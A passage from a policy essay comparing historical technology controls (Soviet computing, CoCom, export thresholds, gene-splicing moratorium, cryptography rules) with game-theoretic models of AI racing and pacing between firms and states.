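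Leese (2023), in *The Cold War Computer Arms Race*, blames much of the gap on the Soviet choice to buy and steal technology. The 1970 economic plan called for a 260 per cent increase in computer production, which Soviet industry could not deliver. Western firms seemed willing to fill the shortage, so the government cut back its own development and dropped most of its independent designs. Theft saved money and time, but a country that relies on copying can only shorten its lag to the time it takes to copy, and can hardly overtake the leader.

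The policy also left the Soviets exposed when Western governments tightened the rules in the late 1970s. They turned increasingly to smuggling, and Galeev and Sastry describe several successful cases in *The Cold War History of Export Controls*. In the worst leak for the West, in the early 1980s, the Japanese company Toshiba Machine and the Norwegian state arms maker Kongsberg supplied computer-controlled machine tools that helped the Soviet navy build quieter submarines. The paperwork described the machines as spare parts or as older models that the rules allowed.

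Central planning is a rival explanation of the gap, and a good deal of evidence supports it. Soviet ministries guarded their own projects and often refused to cooperate. The military built three computer networks, for air defence, missile defence and watching space, and did not connect them. In 1959 Anatoly Kitov, who ran a military computing centre, proposed that the armed forces share their computers with civilian economic planners. He lost his post and his party membership. Galeev and Sastry found that a truck factory, military plants, Intourist and the Soviet Olympic Committee all tried to get the same IBM computer at the same time, sometimes bidding against one another.

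If the embargo had been the main cause, the gap should have closed when sales grew and theft succeeded. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, reported in 1973 that the gap had narrowed, but according to Leese other data contradicted this. A decade later the chief of the Soviet general staff, Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, told an American visitor that his country could not match the quality of American weapons "for a generation or two". He blamed the economic and political system, saying the authorities could not allow computers to spread through Soviet society.

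Planning therefore seems the better explanation of why the Soviet Union had so few computers and used them badly, since the country kept falling short even when it had a working design to copy. The embargo mattered more for the fastest machines, for which the Soviets had no substitute. The weather centre in Moscow had about one-sixteenth of the computing power of its counterpart in Montréal and produced worse forecasts as a result. The two causes also reinforced each other. *Minding the Gap*, a thesis on the 1960s, concludes that Western controls and the Soviet policies adopted in response together widened the gap.

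Nobody has worked out how many months CoCom added to the Western lead. OTA describes a middle position in the American debate, which held that a communist state could eventually get anything it wanted badly enough, and that controls succeeded if they made it wait or pay more. By that standard CoCom had some success. Galeev and Sastry first say that CoCom worked and later call its results mixed. They doubt that the American controls on AI chips can do even that well, because China has large export industries and far better access to foreign engineers than the Soviet Union had.

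The controls also cost the West money. In 1987 a National Academy of Sciences panel estimated that they had cost the American economy about $9.3 billion and 188,000 jobs in 1985. Most of the loss came from sales to other Western countries, whose companies found American licences a nuisance and bought elsewhere. Trade with the East accounted for much less. OTA had already found that communist countries bought little from the United States mainly because they lacked hard currency, and that export controls mattered only in a few industries, including computers. A state that restricts exports to protect its lead may lose more business with friendly countries than with its rival, and the lost sales leave its companies with less money for research.

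### A speed limit that kept moving

In the 1990s the United States decided which computers its export rules covered by using a performance threshold in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), which officials calculated from a computer's design without running it. CoCom ended in 1994, but exports of fast computers to countries such as China, Russia and India still needed an American licence. From 1996 these countries formed the third of four "tiers", and until 2000 the threshold was lower for military buyers there than for civilian ones.

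If computer performance grows steadily, a fixed limit becomes outdated on a predictable schedule. Suppose that ordinary computers double in speed every two years and that the government sets a limit *k* times their present speed. They will reach the limit after 2 log₂ *k* years. A limit eight times the present speed lasts six years, and a limit twice the present speed lasts two. Each doubling of the limit therefore extends the rule's life by two years.

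The next table applies this to the seven increases from 1993 to 2002. The fourth column uses the limit for military buyers and shows how many years each increase would have lasted if ordinary machines had just reached the old limit and kept doubling in performance every two years. The last column shows the time until the next change. The 1993 figure is the general American definition of a supercomputer, previously 195 MTOPS, and the others are the limits for the third tier.

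| Announced | Military buyers (MTOPS) | Civilian buyers (MTOPS) | Expected life (years) | Actual life (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 1993 | 1,500 | 1,500 | 5.9 | 2.0 |
| October 1995 | 2,000 | 7,000 | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| July 1999 | 6,500 | 12,300 | 3.4 | 0.6 |
| February 2000 | 12,500 | 20,000 | 1.9 | 0.6 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 | 2.3 | 0.4 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 | 3.2 | 1.0 |
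| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 | 2.3 | 4.3 |

By the summer of 1999, the rule had fallen so far behind the technology that it covered a desktop computer. Apple's Power Mac G4, released that year, exceeded the limit of 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers. President Clinton had announced a higher limit in July, but Congress required a waiting period before it took effect. Apple exploited the delay in a television advertisement, showing tanks surrounding the computer and telling viewers that the government had classified it as a weapon.

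The limit rose almost a thousandfold in a little over eight years, much more than doubling every two years would predict. Four doublings would have taken it from 195 to about 3,100 MTOPS. Much of the difference came from manufacturers putting more processors in each machine, so a forecast of the threshold's life based on the speed of single chips would have been badly wrong. The server that officials cited in 2002 had 32 of Intel's Itanium processors, equivalent to five more doublings. Each processor contributed about 6,000 MTOPS, three times the limit for a complete computer that a military buyer in China could have bought without a licence in 1996.

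The government also raised the limit before it had to. The law required the president to show that foreign suppliers offered comparable machines, to list their military uses and to assess the danger. *Export Controls* (2002), a report by GAO, the audit office of Congress, found that the administration had relied on what the industry told it about the Itanium servers. Officials expected ten companies to sell them by early 2002. The auditors contacted all ten and found that only Unisys was making one, while others planned to wait until 2003 or later or had no plans to make one. Exporters were not losing much business under the old limit either, since they applied for just 16 licences above it in 2001 and the government approved 15.

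The auditors had made a similar complaint about the 1995 increase, which officials based largely on a Stanford study, *Building on the Basics* (1995). GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) said the study lacked evidence for its conclusion that nobody could control such computers any longer, and had not examined how countries of concern might use them.

The administration had a better argument about linked computers, which was that a buyer who could not get one fast machine could connect many slow ones. In December 2000, GAO itself concluded that this had made the controls ineffective. In 2002 it put more weight on the drawbacks, noting that such clusters were hard to run and that the Defense Department, in an analysis, did not consider them equal to a single large machine. Both points can be true, since a cluster handles some calculations well and others poorly. MTOPS, a single number for theoretical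 speed, could not reflect that difference, and GAO called it outdated and invalid. In April 2006, the Commerce Department replaced it with a measure based on the kind of arithmetic that scientific programs use.

The limit rose as commercial computers got faster, but weapons calculations did not get harder, so the limit stopped reflecting the danger. In 2001 the agency in charge of American nuclear weapons judged that machines of 10,000 MTOPS or more would be of significant use to Chinese weapon designers. By then a Chinese buyer could get 85,000 MTOPS without a licence. Defense officials told GAO that they had based the next limit, 190,000, on the market and what they believed they could control, although computers at or below that level met 98 per cent of their own department's needs. Anyone who writes a performance threshold into AI law faces the same choice. Officials can keep the threshold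 fixed and regulate more and more ordinary products, or raise it and stop controlling machines that can do what first worried them.

### Outspending the rival

The United States also tried to stay ahead by spending more. In 1983 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began the Strategic Computing Program, largely in response to a Japanese government plan to build intelligent computers. Over ten years DARPA spent more than $1 billion through the program on chips, computers with many processors, and AI software. It promised the armed forces a driverless vehicle, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots and a system for planning naval battles. The vehicle could eventually follow roads slowly, but the program did not produce the general machine intelligence its planners had hoped for. Its work on parallel computers was more successful and influenced later supercomputers. Japan's project also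 missed its main goals and ended in the early 1990s. American companies pulled ahead of Japanese ones in that decade, but mostly through microprocessors, personal computers and software developed for commercial customers, so the program deserves only a small part of the credit. Such spending avoids the lost sales and quarrels with allies that export controls cause, but when it works it speeds up the technology, which leaves officials less time to write rules for it.

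## Gene splicing, open science and cryptography: rules on research

CoCom controlled machines that companies could already build. During the same years, American scientists and officials argued about whether research itself should be delayed until rules were written. Geneticists paused some of their experiments, the White House left most university research unrestricted, and the intelligence agencies spent more than twenty years trying to hold back cryptography, the science of codes.

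### The pause on gene splicing

Scientists splice genes by cutting a piece of DNA from one organism and joining it to the DNA of another, often in a bacterium that copies it as it multiplies. They call the product recombinant DNA. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to splice DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. The biologist Robert Pollack called to warn him about putting such genes into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, and Berg postponed that part of the work.

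Splicing soon became much easier, and in July 1974 a committee led by Berg asked scientists everywhere to defer experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and experiments that would insert DNA from animal viruses. The committee did not ask them to stop other gene splicing, but it advised care with animal DNA.

The moratorium lasted about seven months. In February 1975 some 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and on the last morning they agreed to resume most of the work under safeguards. Fredrickson (1991) recounts in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* that only four or five people voted against the final statement. One was James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, who had joined the call for the moratorium. The next day a committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main government funder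 of medical research, adopted the statement as interim rules. Fredrickson, who became director of NIH that year, issued its full guidelines in the summer of 1976.

The guidelines banned some experiments and assigned the rest to levels of containment. Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* describes four kinds of laboratory, from P1, the standard of an ordinary hospital laboratory, to P4, where scientists worked through glove ports in airtight cabinets. The guidelines also set three standards for the bacteria. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, the middle standard, EK2, required a strain so weakened that only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. For EK3, scientists also had to test the strain's safety by feeding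 it to animals.

These rules faced the Collingridge dilemma because they restricted the experiments that could show how dangerous the work was. Some evidence still emerged, and in June 1977 experts at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, agreed that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was harmless and that spliced DNA could not make it cause disease. NIH then took eighteen months to revise the guidelines, with public hearings, a 136-page proposal and 170 written responses. After completing that revision in December 1978, it changed them about every three months, mostly to loosen them.

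In his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir, LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who served on the NIH committee, explains the delay. He writes that the 1976 guidelines had no clear revision procedure, so a proposal to relax them could itself look like a violation. Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, praise the guidelines for allowing timely relaxation, but this is truer of the 1978 version than of the 1976 one.

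Walters, a committee member, estimates that Asilomar and the rules set research back by two or three years at most, though he offers no calculation. The United States lost less of its lead than that, because scientists abroad also observed the moratorium and their governments wrote similar rules. By 1983 American guidelines were the most liberal among the six leading countries and Japan's were the strictest. American companies and investors put more than $1 billion into the new biotechnology that year. Eisner reported in *Report Cites Threats To U.S. Leadership In Biotechnology* that a later OTA study still ranked the United States first. The pause evidently did not prevent that success, which was probably due mostly to generous research funding and venture capital.

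### Why the pause held, and what it left out

The people who called for the moratorium worked in a small field where most of the leading scientists knew one another. Berg chose the final guest list for Asilomar himself. NIH and the National Science Foundation paid for most of the research in the United States, so scientists who broke the rules risked their income. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, tried an unauthorised gene therapy on two patients abroad, and NIH punished him through his grants. The 2023 letter asking AI laboratories to pause had no such funder behind it.

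NIH had no such power over companies. Members of Congress introduced sixteen bills on recombinant DNA in 1977, partly to extend the guidelines to industry, but none reached the floor of the House or Senate. Many companies voluntarily submitted their work for review.

Commercial rivalry was already beginning. Stanford applied for a patent on Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer's splicing method in November 1974, during the moratorium, and Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. By the end of 1981 there were more than eighty such companies, and a request to stop work would probably have met much more resistance. Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, doubts that the same approach could settle newer disputes, such as those over stem cells, that involve money or disagreements about religion and ethics. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*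 (2026) makes a similar argument about AI, saying that commercial rivals rarely hold back, though scientific rivals may.

Some critics objected at the time that the scientists were regulating themselves. Science for the People, an activist group that included prominent geneticists, sent the conference an open letter asking for the moratorium to continue until the public had a say. The participants never formally discussed the letter. Events in Cambridge, Massachusetts, suggest that many of them were wrong to fear that outsiders would shut the research down. In 1976 the city council stopped P3 and P4 work at Harvard and MIT for six months while a citizens' board studied the matter. Its members included a nurse, a social worker and a former mayor who owned a heating-oil business, and none had known anything about recombinant DNA. After more than 75 hours of testimony, they recommended letting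 the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines, with a few additions.

Later critics complained that Asilomar had ignored the ethics of altering human genes, the effect of modified crops on the environment, and biological warfare. Berg and Singer reply that the organisers deliberately kept the agenda narrow because they had little time and such applications seemed remote. This is a fair answer about gene therapy, which doctors first tried with official approval in 1990, but a weaker one about weapons. Five Soviet scientists attended, and one told the others that a politically divided world could still have an undivided science. By then the secret Soviet germ weapons programme had begun to take up the new genetics. Berg writes that scientists universally observed the moratorium, but nobody at Asilomar could have checked what military laboratories were doing.

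### Soviet visitors and open laboratories

Some American officials wanted to limit who could learn about research in physics and engineering, though they did not ask researchers to stop it. In February 1980 the Commerce Department warned the organisers of a computer-memory conference in California that export rules applied to their meeting, and they withdrew their invitations to scientists from the Soviet bloc. In August 1982 the Defense Department forced the withdrawal of about a hundred papers from an optics conference in San Diego. When the National Science Foundation began setting up supercomputer centres at universities in 1985, security officials wanted to keep Soviet-bloc scientists off the machines. Universities objected that they would have to sort their students and visitors by nationality.

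By then an expert panel led by Dale Corson, a nuclear physicist and former president of Cornell University, had examined the problem for the National Academy of Sciences, with money from the Defense Department among others. The Corson report, *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), accepted that the Soviet Union had acquired a great deal of American technology but found that universities and open publication had contributed little. The panel wanted to leave nearly all university research free and to classify the small part that needed secrecy. It allowed limited controls on research between these two categories if the work met several conditions, including a short path from discovery to military use and a large, early benefit to the Soviet Union.

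The panel preferred "security by accomplishment" to "security through secrecy", phrases that the Federation of American Scientists (2012) quotes from its report. The argument is about relative speed. Suppose that secrecy slows the leader to a fraction *s* of its former pace and the follower to a fraction *f*. The lead then changes by *s* − *f* months every month, so secrecy widens it only by slowing the follower more. If secrecy slows the leader by a tenth and the follower by a twentieth, the lead shrinks by 0.6 months a year. The panel thought universities were a minor source of leaks, so it had reason to expect *f* to stay close to one. Secrecy would also lower *s* by keeping American researchers from colleagues' work that they needed to build on.

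The history of computing gives this argument some support. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) notes that DARPA encouraged the researchers it funded to publish, even though it served the military. Early users of its network, ARPANET, spread a common set of standards, which gave the Internet Protocol an early lead over rival designs. Researchers at Berkeley gave away the source code of Ingres, an early database system, and some of them later started companies to sell the technology. These cases show that openness spread ideas quickly among Americans, but not how much the Soviet Union learned from the same publications. Soviet trouble copying IBM's computers suggests that reading about an advance was far from enough to reproduce it.

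President Reagan adopted much of the panel's advice in September 1985 in National Security Decision Directive 189, the *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*. The directive covers federally funded "fundamental research" at universities and laboratories, meaning basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish. It says the results should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible", and an agency that wants to control them has to classify them. The agency must consider classification before it awards the grant, so researchers know the terms when they begin. The directive does not cover industrial development or companies' proprietary research.

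The directive also permits any restriction that existing statutes provide for, including export controls, which left officials a legal way to limit access to university supercomputers. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, warned of a loophole in the directive and its accompanying memorandum. Even so, the policy outlasted the Soviet Union. As national security adviser, Rice (2001) confirmed in *Condoleezza Rice Letter on NSDD 189* that it remained in force. The Defense Department later reaffirmed it in a memorandum that the universities' association, AAU, published as *DOD Reaffirms that Fundamental Research Results Should be Unrestricted*.

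### Cryptography

The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, had a near monopoly on advanced cryptography until the 1970s. In 1976 two Stanford researchers, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, published a method that let strangers agree on a secret key over an open line. In July 1977 an NSA employee, Joseph Meyer, warned a professional society that speakers at a coming conference might break the arms export rules. The agency denied prompting the warning. In 1978 the government imposed secrecy orders on two inventions, including a cipher device by George Davida, a Wisconsin professor. It lifted both orders within months after protests.

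Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, then tried persuasion. Corson (1983), in *What price security?*, quotes him describing scientists' wish to publish and the government's need to protect information as two "powerful forces" in tension. In 1981 a study group of academics and officials recommended that authors voluntarily send their papers to the NSA before publication. Davida, a member of the group, dissented. Some authors took part, but the agency had no good way to respond to those who refused. In 1989 Xerox held back a cryptography paper after the NSA objected, but the programmer John Gilmore obtained a copy and posted it online.

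The agency had more power over exports, because American law classed encryption as a munition. From 1992 companies could get quick approval to export popular ciphers if the keys were no longer than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and each added bit doubles the work of trying them all. In August 1995 a French student, Damien Doligez, broke a message from the export version of the Netscape browser in eight days, using about 120 workstations and a few larger computers. In January 1997 a graduate student at Berkeley broke another 40-bit key in three and a half hours.

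If attackers' computers double in speed every two years, each extra bit protects a message for two more years, so a 56-bit key should last 32 years longer than a 40-bit one. Even so, in July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, broke a 56-bit key in 56 hours with a special machine that cost less than $250,000. As computers improved, the speed limits on them grew stricter, but the key limits left legally exported products easier to break, for criminals and foreign spies as well as the NSA.

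In April 1993 the Clinton administration offered a compromise called the Clipper chip. It encrypted telephone calls with 80-bit keys, but two government agencies would each hold half of each chip's key, and police with legal authority could obtain both halves. The next year Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that a user could forge the data that identified the chip to the police. Only a 16-bit checksum protected that data, so a computer could find a forgery that passed in about 65,000 tries. Few people outside the government bought phones with the chip, and foreign customers had little reason to want encryption that American officials could open.

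Controls on software were also hard to enforce. In 1997 supporters of the encryption program PGP legally exported its source code as printed books, which volunteers in Europe scanned back into computers. Foreign companies sold strong encryption, and American firms complained of lost sales. In 1999 a federal appeals panel found that the limits on publishing source code violated free speech, but the court withdrew the ruling to rehear the case. In January 2000 the government allowed companies to export retail encryption of any key length to most countries after a technical review.

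The controls probably delayed the spread of strong encryption in ordinary software during the 1990s. How much intelligence the NSA gained from this is secret, and that secrecy made the policy hard to correct. Outsiders could show that the permitted keys were weak, but only the government could say what it would lose by allowing stronger ones, and the NSA, which it relied on for advice, benefited from weak ones. Geneticists, by contrast, could publish evidence that their work was safer than they had feared, and NIH, which wanted the research to succeed, had no reason to keep rules it no longer needed.

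The export rules kept causing harm after the government relaxed them. They had also limited the public keys that set up a secure connection to 512 bits, though such keys need to be much longer than ordinary ones to be equally safe. Software makers had built this export mode into their products, and many servers still accepted it fifteen years later. In March 2015 researchers announced an attack called FREAK, in which someone on the network tricks a browser and a website into using a 512-bit key. Breaking one took about seven hours and $100 of rented computing. More than a third of websites with trusted certificates were vulnerable at first, including the NSA's. Two months later another team announced Logjam, which exploited the export version of Diffie and Hellman's method. Most vulnerable servers shared the same few prime numbers, so after about a week of calculation on one prime, an attacker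 could break each connection that used it in roughly a minute.

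## Models and experiments on racing and slowing down

Nobody can rerun the arms talks of 1969 to see what a different offer would have achieved, so game theorists study imaginary races simple enough to solve. They specify what each player wants, knows and can do, then look for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player would gain by changing only their own. The results follow from the assumptions, so a model can show what an argument for racing or pacing depends on, but someone still has to check the assumptions against the world.

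### Cutting corners to finish first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) sets out the model that many later writers start from. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team draws a random capability between 0 and a maximum *µ*, then chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

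Most of the results are unsurprising. The danger falls when skill counts for more than cutting corners (a large *µ*) and when the teams dislike each other less, and it usually rises with the number of teams. The odd result concerns information. Armstrong and his colleagues solved the model for teams that know nobody's capability, including their own, for teams that know only their own, and for teams that know everyone's. For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

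| Two teams | Know nobody's capability | Know only their own | Know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill matters a lot, full enmity (*µ* = 2, *e* = 1) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Skill matters little, half enmity (*µ* = 0.5, *e* = 0.5) | 50% | 78% | 67% |

A team that knows neither team's capability expects to win half the time, so it has good reason to want its own AI to be safe. A team that learns it is weak can win only by skimping on safety. When both teams' capabilities are public, the stronger team always wins, but it has to cut its precautions until competing is no longer worthwhile for its rival. Its safety level then equals its margin over the rival divided by *e*. At full enmity, a leader with a margin of 0.3 takes a 70 per cent risk of disaster. Ignorance is the safest condition in both rows. In the second row, though, public knowledge is less dangerous than private knowledge. Armstrong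 and colleagues found this exception where skill matters little and enmity is low.

Each team in this model chooses once and never sees what the others did. Teams cannot reward a rival for restraint or respond when a rival abandons it, so the model cannot represent pacing as a policy that teams sustain over time.

### Two firms and a rising safety threshold

In September 2026, after the head of one AI company had called for pacing, Fudenberg and Koh asked in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without a government forcing them to. In their model, each firm picks a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing) at every moment, and its capability is the sum of its past speeds. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research and institutions, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1.

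No disaster can occur while the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold. Above it, both firms face a hazard, the rate at which a disaster occurs given that it has not yet happened. The hazard depends on how far the frontier is above the threshold and never falls as that distance grows. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. The danger comes from having the capability, so a firm that pauses above the threshold remains at risk until safety catches up.

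A firm's profit grows at rate *α* with its own capability and shrinks at rate *β* with its rival's, and *α* is larger than *β*. Both firms' profits grow at *α* − *β* if both race, and at *g*(*α* − *β*) if both keep exactly to the threshold.

The simplest case has a constant hazard *λ* everywhere above the threshold. Write *r* for the rate at which the firms discount future profits. For two firms that start level with the threshold, each unit of current profit is worth

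- 1 / [*r* − *g*(*α* − *β*)] if they pace together, and
- 1 / [*r* − (*α* − *β*) + *λ*] if they race together.

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when the hazard *λ* ≥ (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*). If safety advances at half the maximum speed (*g* = 0.5) and *α* − *β* is 0.2 a year, racing adds ten percentage points to annual growth. A hazard of 0.1 a year, or nearly a 10 per cent chance of disaster in the first year, is enough to cancel that gain.

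This inequality compares two things the firms could do together, so by itself it does not establish that either firm would keep to the slower course. That depends on how its rival would respond to a breach. Fudenberg and Koh show that pacing can be an equilibrium at or above the same figure, provided each firm sees the other's capability. A firm that breaks away then gains no head start, because its rival can begin racing at once, and both get the value of racing together.

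Racing can also be an equilibrium at that hazard. If a firm's rival will race whatever happens, the rival's progress harms the firm either way, so by slowing down the firm gives up all the growth from its own capability, (1 − *g*)*α*. A leader in that position slows down only if the hazard exceeds this larger amount, which is 0.25 a year when *α* = 0.5 and *β* = 0.3.

| Hazard | In the example | Equilibria |
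|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | Below 0.10 a year | Racing only |
| Between the limits | 0.10 to 0.25 a year | Racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)*α* | Above 0.25 a year | Pacing only |

The same limits apply when the hazard grows with distance, but *λ* is then an "effective hazard", the constant rate that would give racing from the threshold the same value. "Only" applies to the two strategies Fudenberg and Koh compare, and they do not claim to have found every equilibrium.

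Between the limits, each firm will do what it expects the other to do, although both would earn more if both paced. An agreement there mainly has to convince each firm that the other will pace. Below the lower limit, each firm would rather race even if it were sure the other would pace, so a government that wanted them to pace would have to compel them.

A late start also makes pacing harder. With the same numbers, a hazard of 0.15 and a discount rate of 0.3 a year, two level firms that have moved a little above the threshold will pause and wait for safety to catch up. But if catching up would take more than about a year, they prefer to race on, because during a long pause they would lose growth and remain exposed. Faster safety research makes pacing easier. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the lower limit falls from 0.10 to 0.04 a year, because firms give up less growth by keeping to the threshold.

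Two assumptions favour pacing. The first is that both firms know exactly where the threshold lies. The second is that the threshold rises at the same speed whatever the firms do, although in practice safety researchers may need the newest models to study. The assumption that the firms care only about their own lost profits works against pacing, because they would slow down at a lower hazard if they also counted harm to everyone else.

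### A hidden lead

AI companies use models internally before they release them. To represent this, Fudenberg and Koh add a lag *L* between when a firm develops a capability and when its rival sees it and the firm begins to profit from it. A firm can race for the length of the lag while its rival still paces. The rival races too once it finds out, but the firm that cheated keeps a capability lead of *L*(1 − *g*), so a longer lag makes cheating more profitable.

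With a constant hazard and the values already used (*α* = 0.5, *β* = 0.3, *g* = 0.5, *r* = 0.3), their condition gives the longest lag at which the firms can still sustain pacing:

| Hazard per year | Longest lag |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | None |
| 0.12 | 8 months |
| 0.15 | 22 months |
| 0.20 | 55 months |

At 0.25 or above, any lag will do, because neither firm wants to break away even when the other can't see it. The months come from invented values, so the pattern is more useful than the exact figures. Firms that are only slightly better off pacing need to see each other's work almost immediately, while firms that fear disaster more can tolerate some secrecy. Fudenberg and Koh suggest shortening the lag with an embedded evaluator, an outside inspector who works inside an AI company with access like an employee's.

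This is compatible with Armstrong's finding that information is dangerous, because the two models concern different kinds of information. Armstrong's teams learn how close the race is before they make their only choice, and a close race tempts them to gamble. Fudenberg and Koh's firms learn whether a rival has broken away while they can still respond, and the prospect of that response deters rivals from breaking away. Real disclosure would reveal both kinds of information. An inspector could instead report whether each company had kept to an agreed speed, without publishing exactly how capable its models were. That would provide most of the deterrence with less temptation to gamble, though neither model tests this arrangement.

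### Three laboratories and one prize

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, November 2026) models a similar race numerically. Three laboratories go through a "takeoff", which begins with AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory chooses a fixed share of its compute for capability research, uses 5 per cent for safety research, and serves customers with the rest. The total supply of compute doubles every six months, so a laboratory that halves its capability research share finishes only about four months later.

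| | Share of compute for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| No prize for speed, laboratories still choose separately | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One common rule for all | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The three laboratories race because they compete for commercial leadership and because they share the hazard. A year's head start multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by about 2.5. A catastrophe at any laboratory ruins all three, so each bears only a third of the loss its own speed threatens to cause. Gan compares the two forces by asking how much an extra month of delay must reduce the total hazard of the takeoff before a laboratory will accept the delay. Under a common rule, the required reduction is 0.0025, which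 only compensates for getting the profits later. A racing laboratory requires 0.083, of which 0.005 comes from sharing the hazard and 0.075 from the contest for leadership.

The contest for the prize and the laboratories' failure to take full account of the hazard they create multiply each other's effect on risk, so no single percentage describes the part that either plays. Removing the contest first closes 91 per cent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. Removing it after the laboratories have taken full account of the hazard closes only 39 per cent.

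One laboratory achieves little by slowing down alone. Suppose it cuts its research to the share of compute it would use under the common rule. Its own contribution to the hazard nearly vanishes, but its two rivals account for the other two-thirds. If they carried on unchanged, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 61 per cent. They also cut their research, from 50 to 35 per cent of their compute, which brings the risk down to 57 per cent. The first laboratory gives up most of its chance at the prize, and the risk falls by about a quarter as much as it would under a common rule.

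For the same reason, Gan concludes that the White House accord of September 2026, in which six companies accepted safety controls and audits, does not slow the race in his model. The accord leaves every laboratory free to choose its speed. Audits could still reduce risk by making companies put more effort into safety, but the laboratories would cancel part of the gain by racing harder. If each devoted 25 per cent of its compute to safety, research would rise to 75 per cent and the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 54 per cent. Adding a common rule to the same safety effort would lower it to 4.1 per cent.

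The inputs describe a scenario and are not estimates. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the contest so that racing laboratories would choose to spend half their compute on research. The speed of the race is therefore an assumption, and the contest's role is large partly because it covers whatever the other forces could not explain. If the race carries a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe, the common rule lowers it to 3.8 per cent, a far smaller gain.

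The benefit of delay also depends on what researchers learn during it. In Gan's baseline, a year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later level of capability to about 36 per cent of what it would have been. If safety research achieved nothing, slowing down would only prolong exposure to danger, so the racing laboratories would not choose it and a common rule would not require it.

The model's most important omission, for a state that wants to keep a lead, is foreign rivals. The common rule lengthens the takeoff by 51 months, so a country that imposed it only on its own companies would need a lead longer than that to finish ahead of a follower that kept racing. The version with a 12-month limit requires a much smaller lead, but the risk remains at 47 per cent. Gan also finds that laboratories would slow to the common-rule pace if each published all its findings immediately, since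 none could get ahead. Foreign competitors would also read the findings, so a government that ended the domestic race this way would give up its lead.

### Two countries

Models in which the players are two countries rather than companies have led to opposite conclusions. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (May 2026), Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues argued that a moratorium on superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, can serve a state's own interest. In their model, each of two states either races, with a 15 per cent risk of disaster if it wins, or pauses, which removes that risk but lowers its chance of winning. The crucial quantity is *C*, the harm from losing control of the AI relative to the value of winning safely, so *C* = 2 means that losing control is twice as bad as winning safely is good.

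Suppose the states are evenly matched, the winner takes everything and luck plays a small part in the contest. The formulas in the paper's appendix then imply that both states race if *C* is below about 1.6 and both pause if it is above about 8.9. Between those values, each state wants to do whatever the other does, so the outcome depends on whether they trust each other. When luck plays a larger part, the two limits fall to about 0.8 and 2.2 because racing gives a less reliable advantage.

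A lead changes the result. A leader that would win 88 per cent of the time if both states made the same choice still wins 62 per cent of the time if it pauses while the follower races, so it is willing to pause alone once *C* exceeds about 1.4. The follower has little to lose and keeps racing until *C* reaches about 3.6. Between these values, the leader pauses and the follower races, which Roussel and colleagues call "subversion". A state well ahead can thus be cautious more easily than its rival, though its example may not be enough to persuade the rival to pause.

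The model's assumptions favor a moratorium. A pause removes every risk and only delays the prize, which one of the states still wins in the end. The states also choose only once. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly fear losing control, citing opinion polls, open letters and the safety institutes that several countries have founded. These show concern, but they do not show what value of *C* a president would act on. Two of the seven researchers belong to the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

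Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, first posted in December 2025, reached the bleaker conclusion that no catastrophe is large enough to deter a race. Two states are close to deploying artificial general intelligence, AI that can do all the mental work people do. The first to deploy pays a cost *I*. With probability *π* the AI is safe and the leader gets most of its value *V*, while the follower gets a share *S*. Otherwise both suffer a ruin of size *D*. The payoffs are

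- leader: (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*
- follower: *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*.

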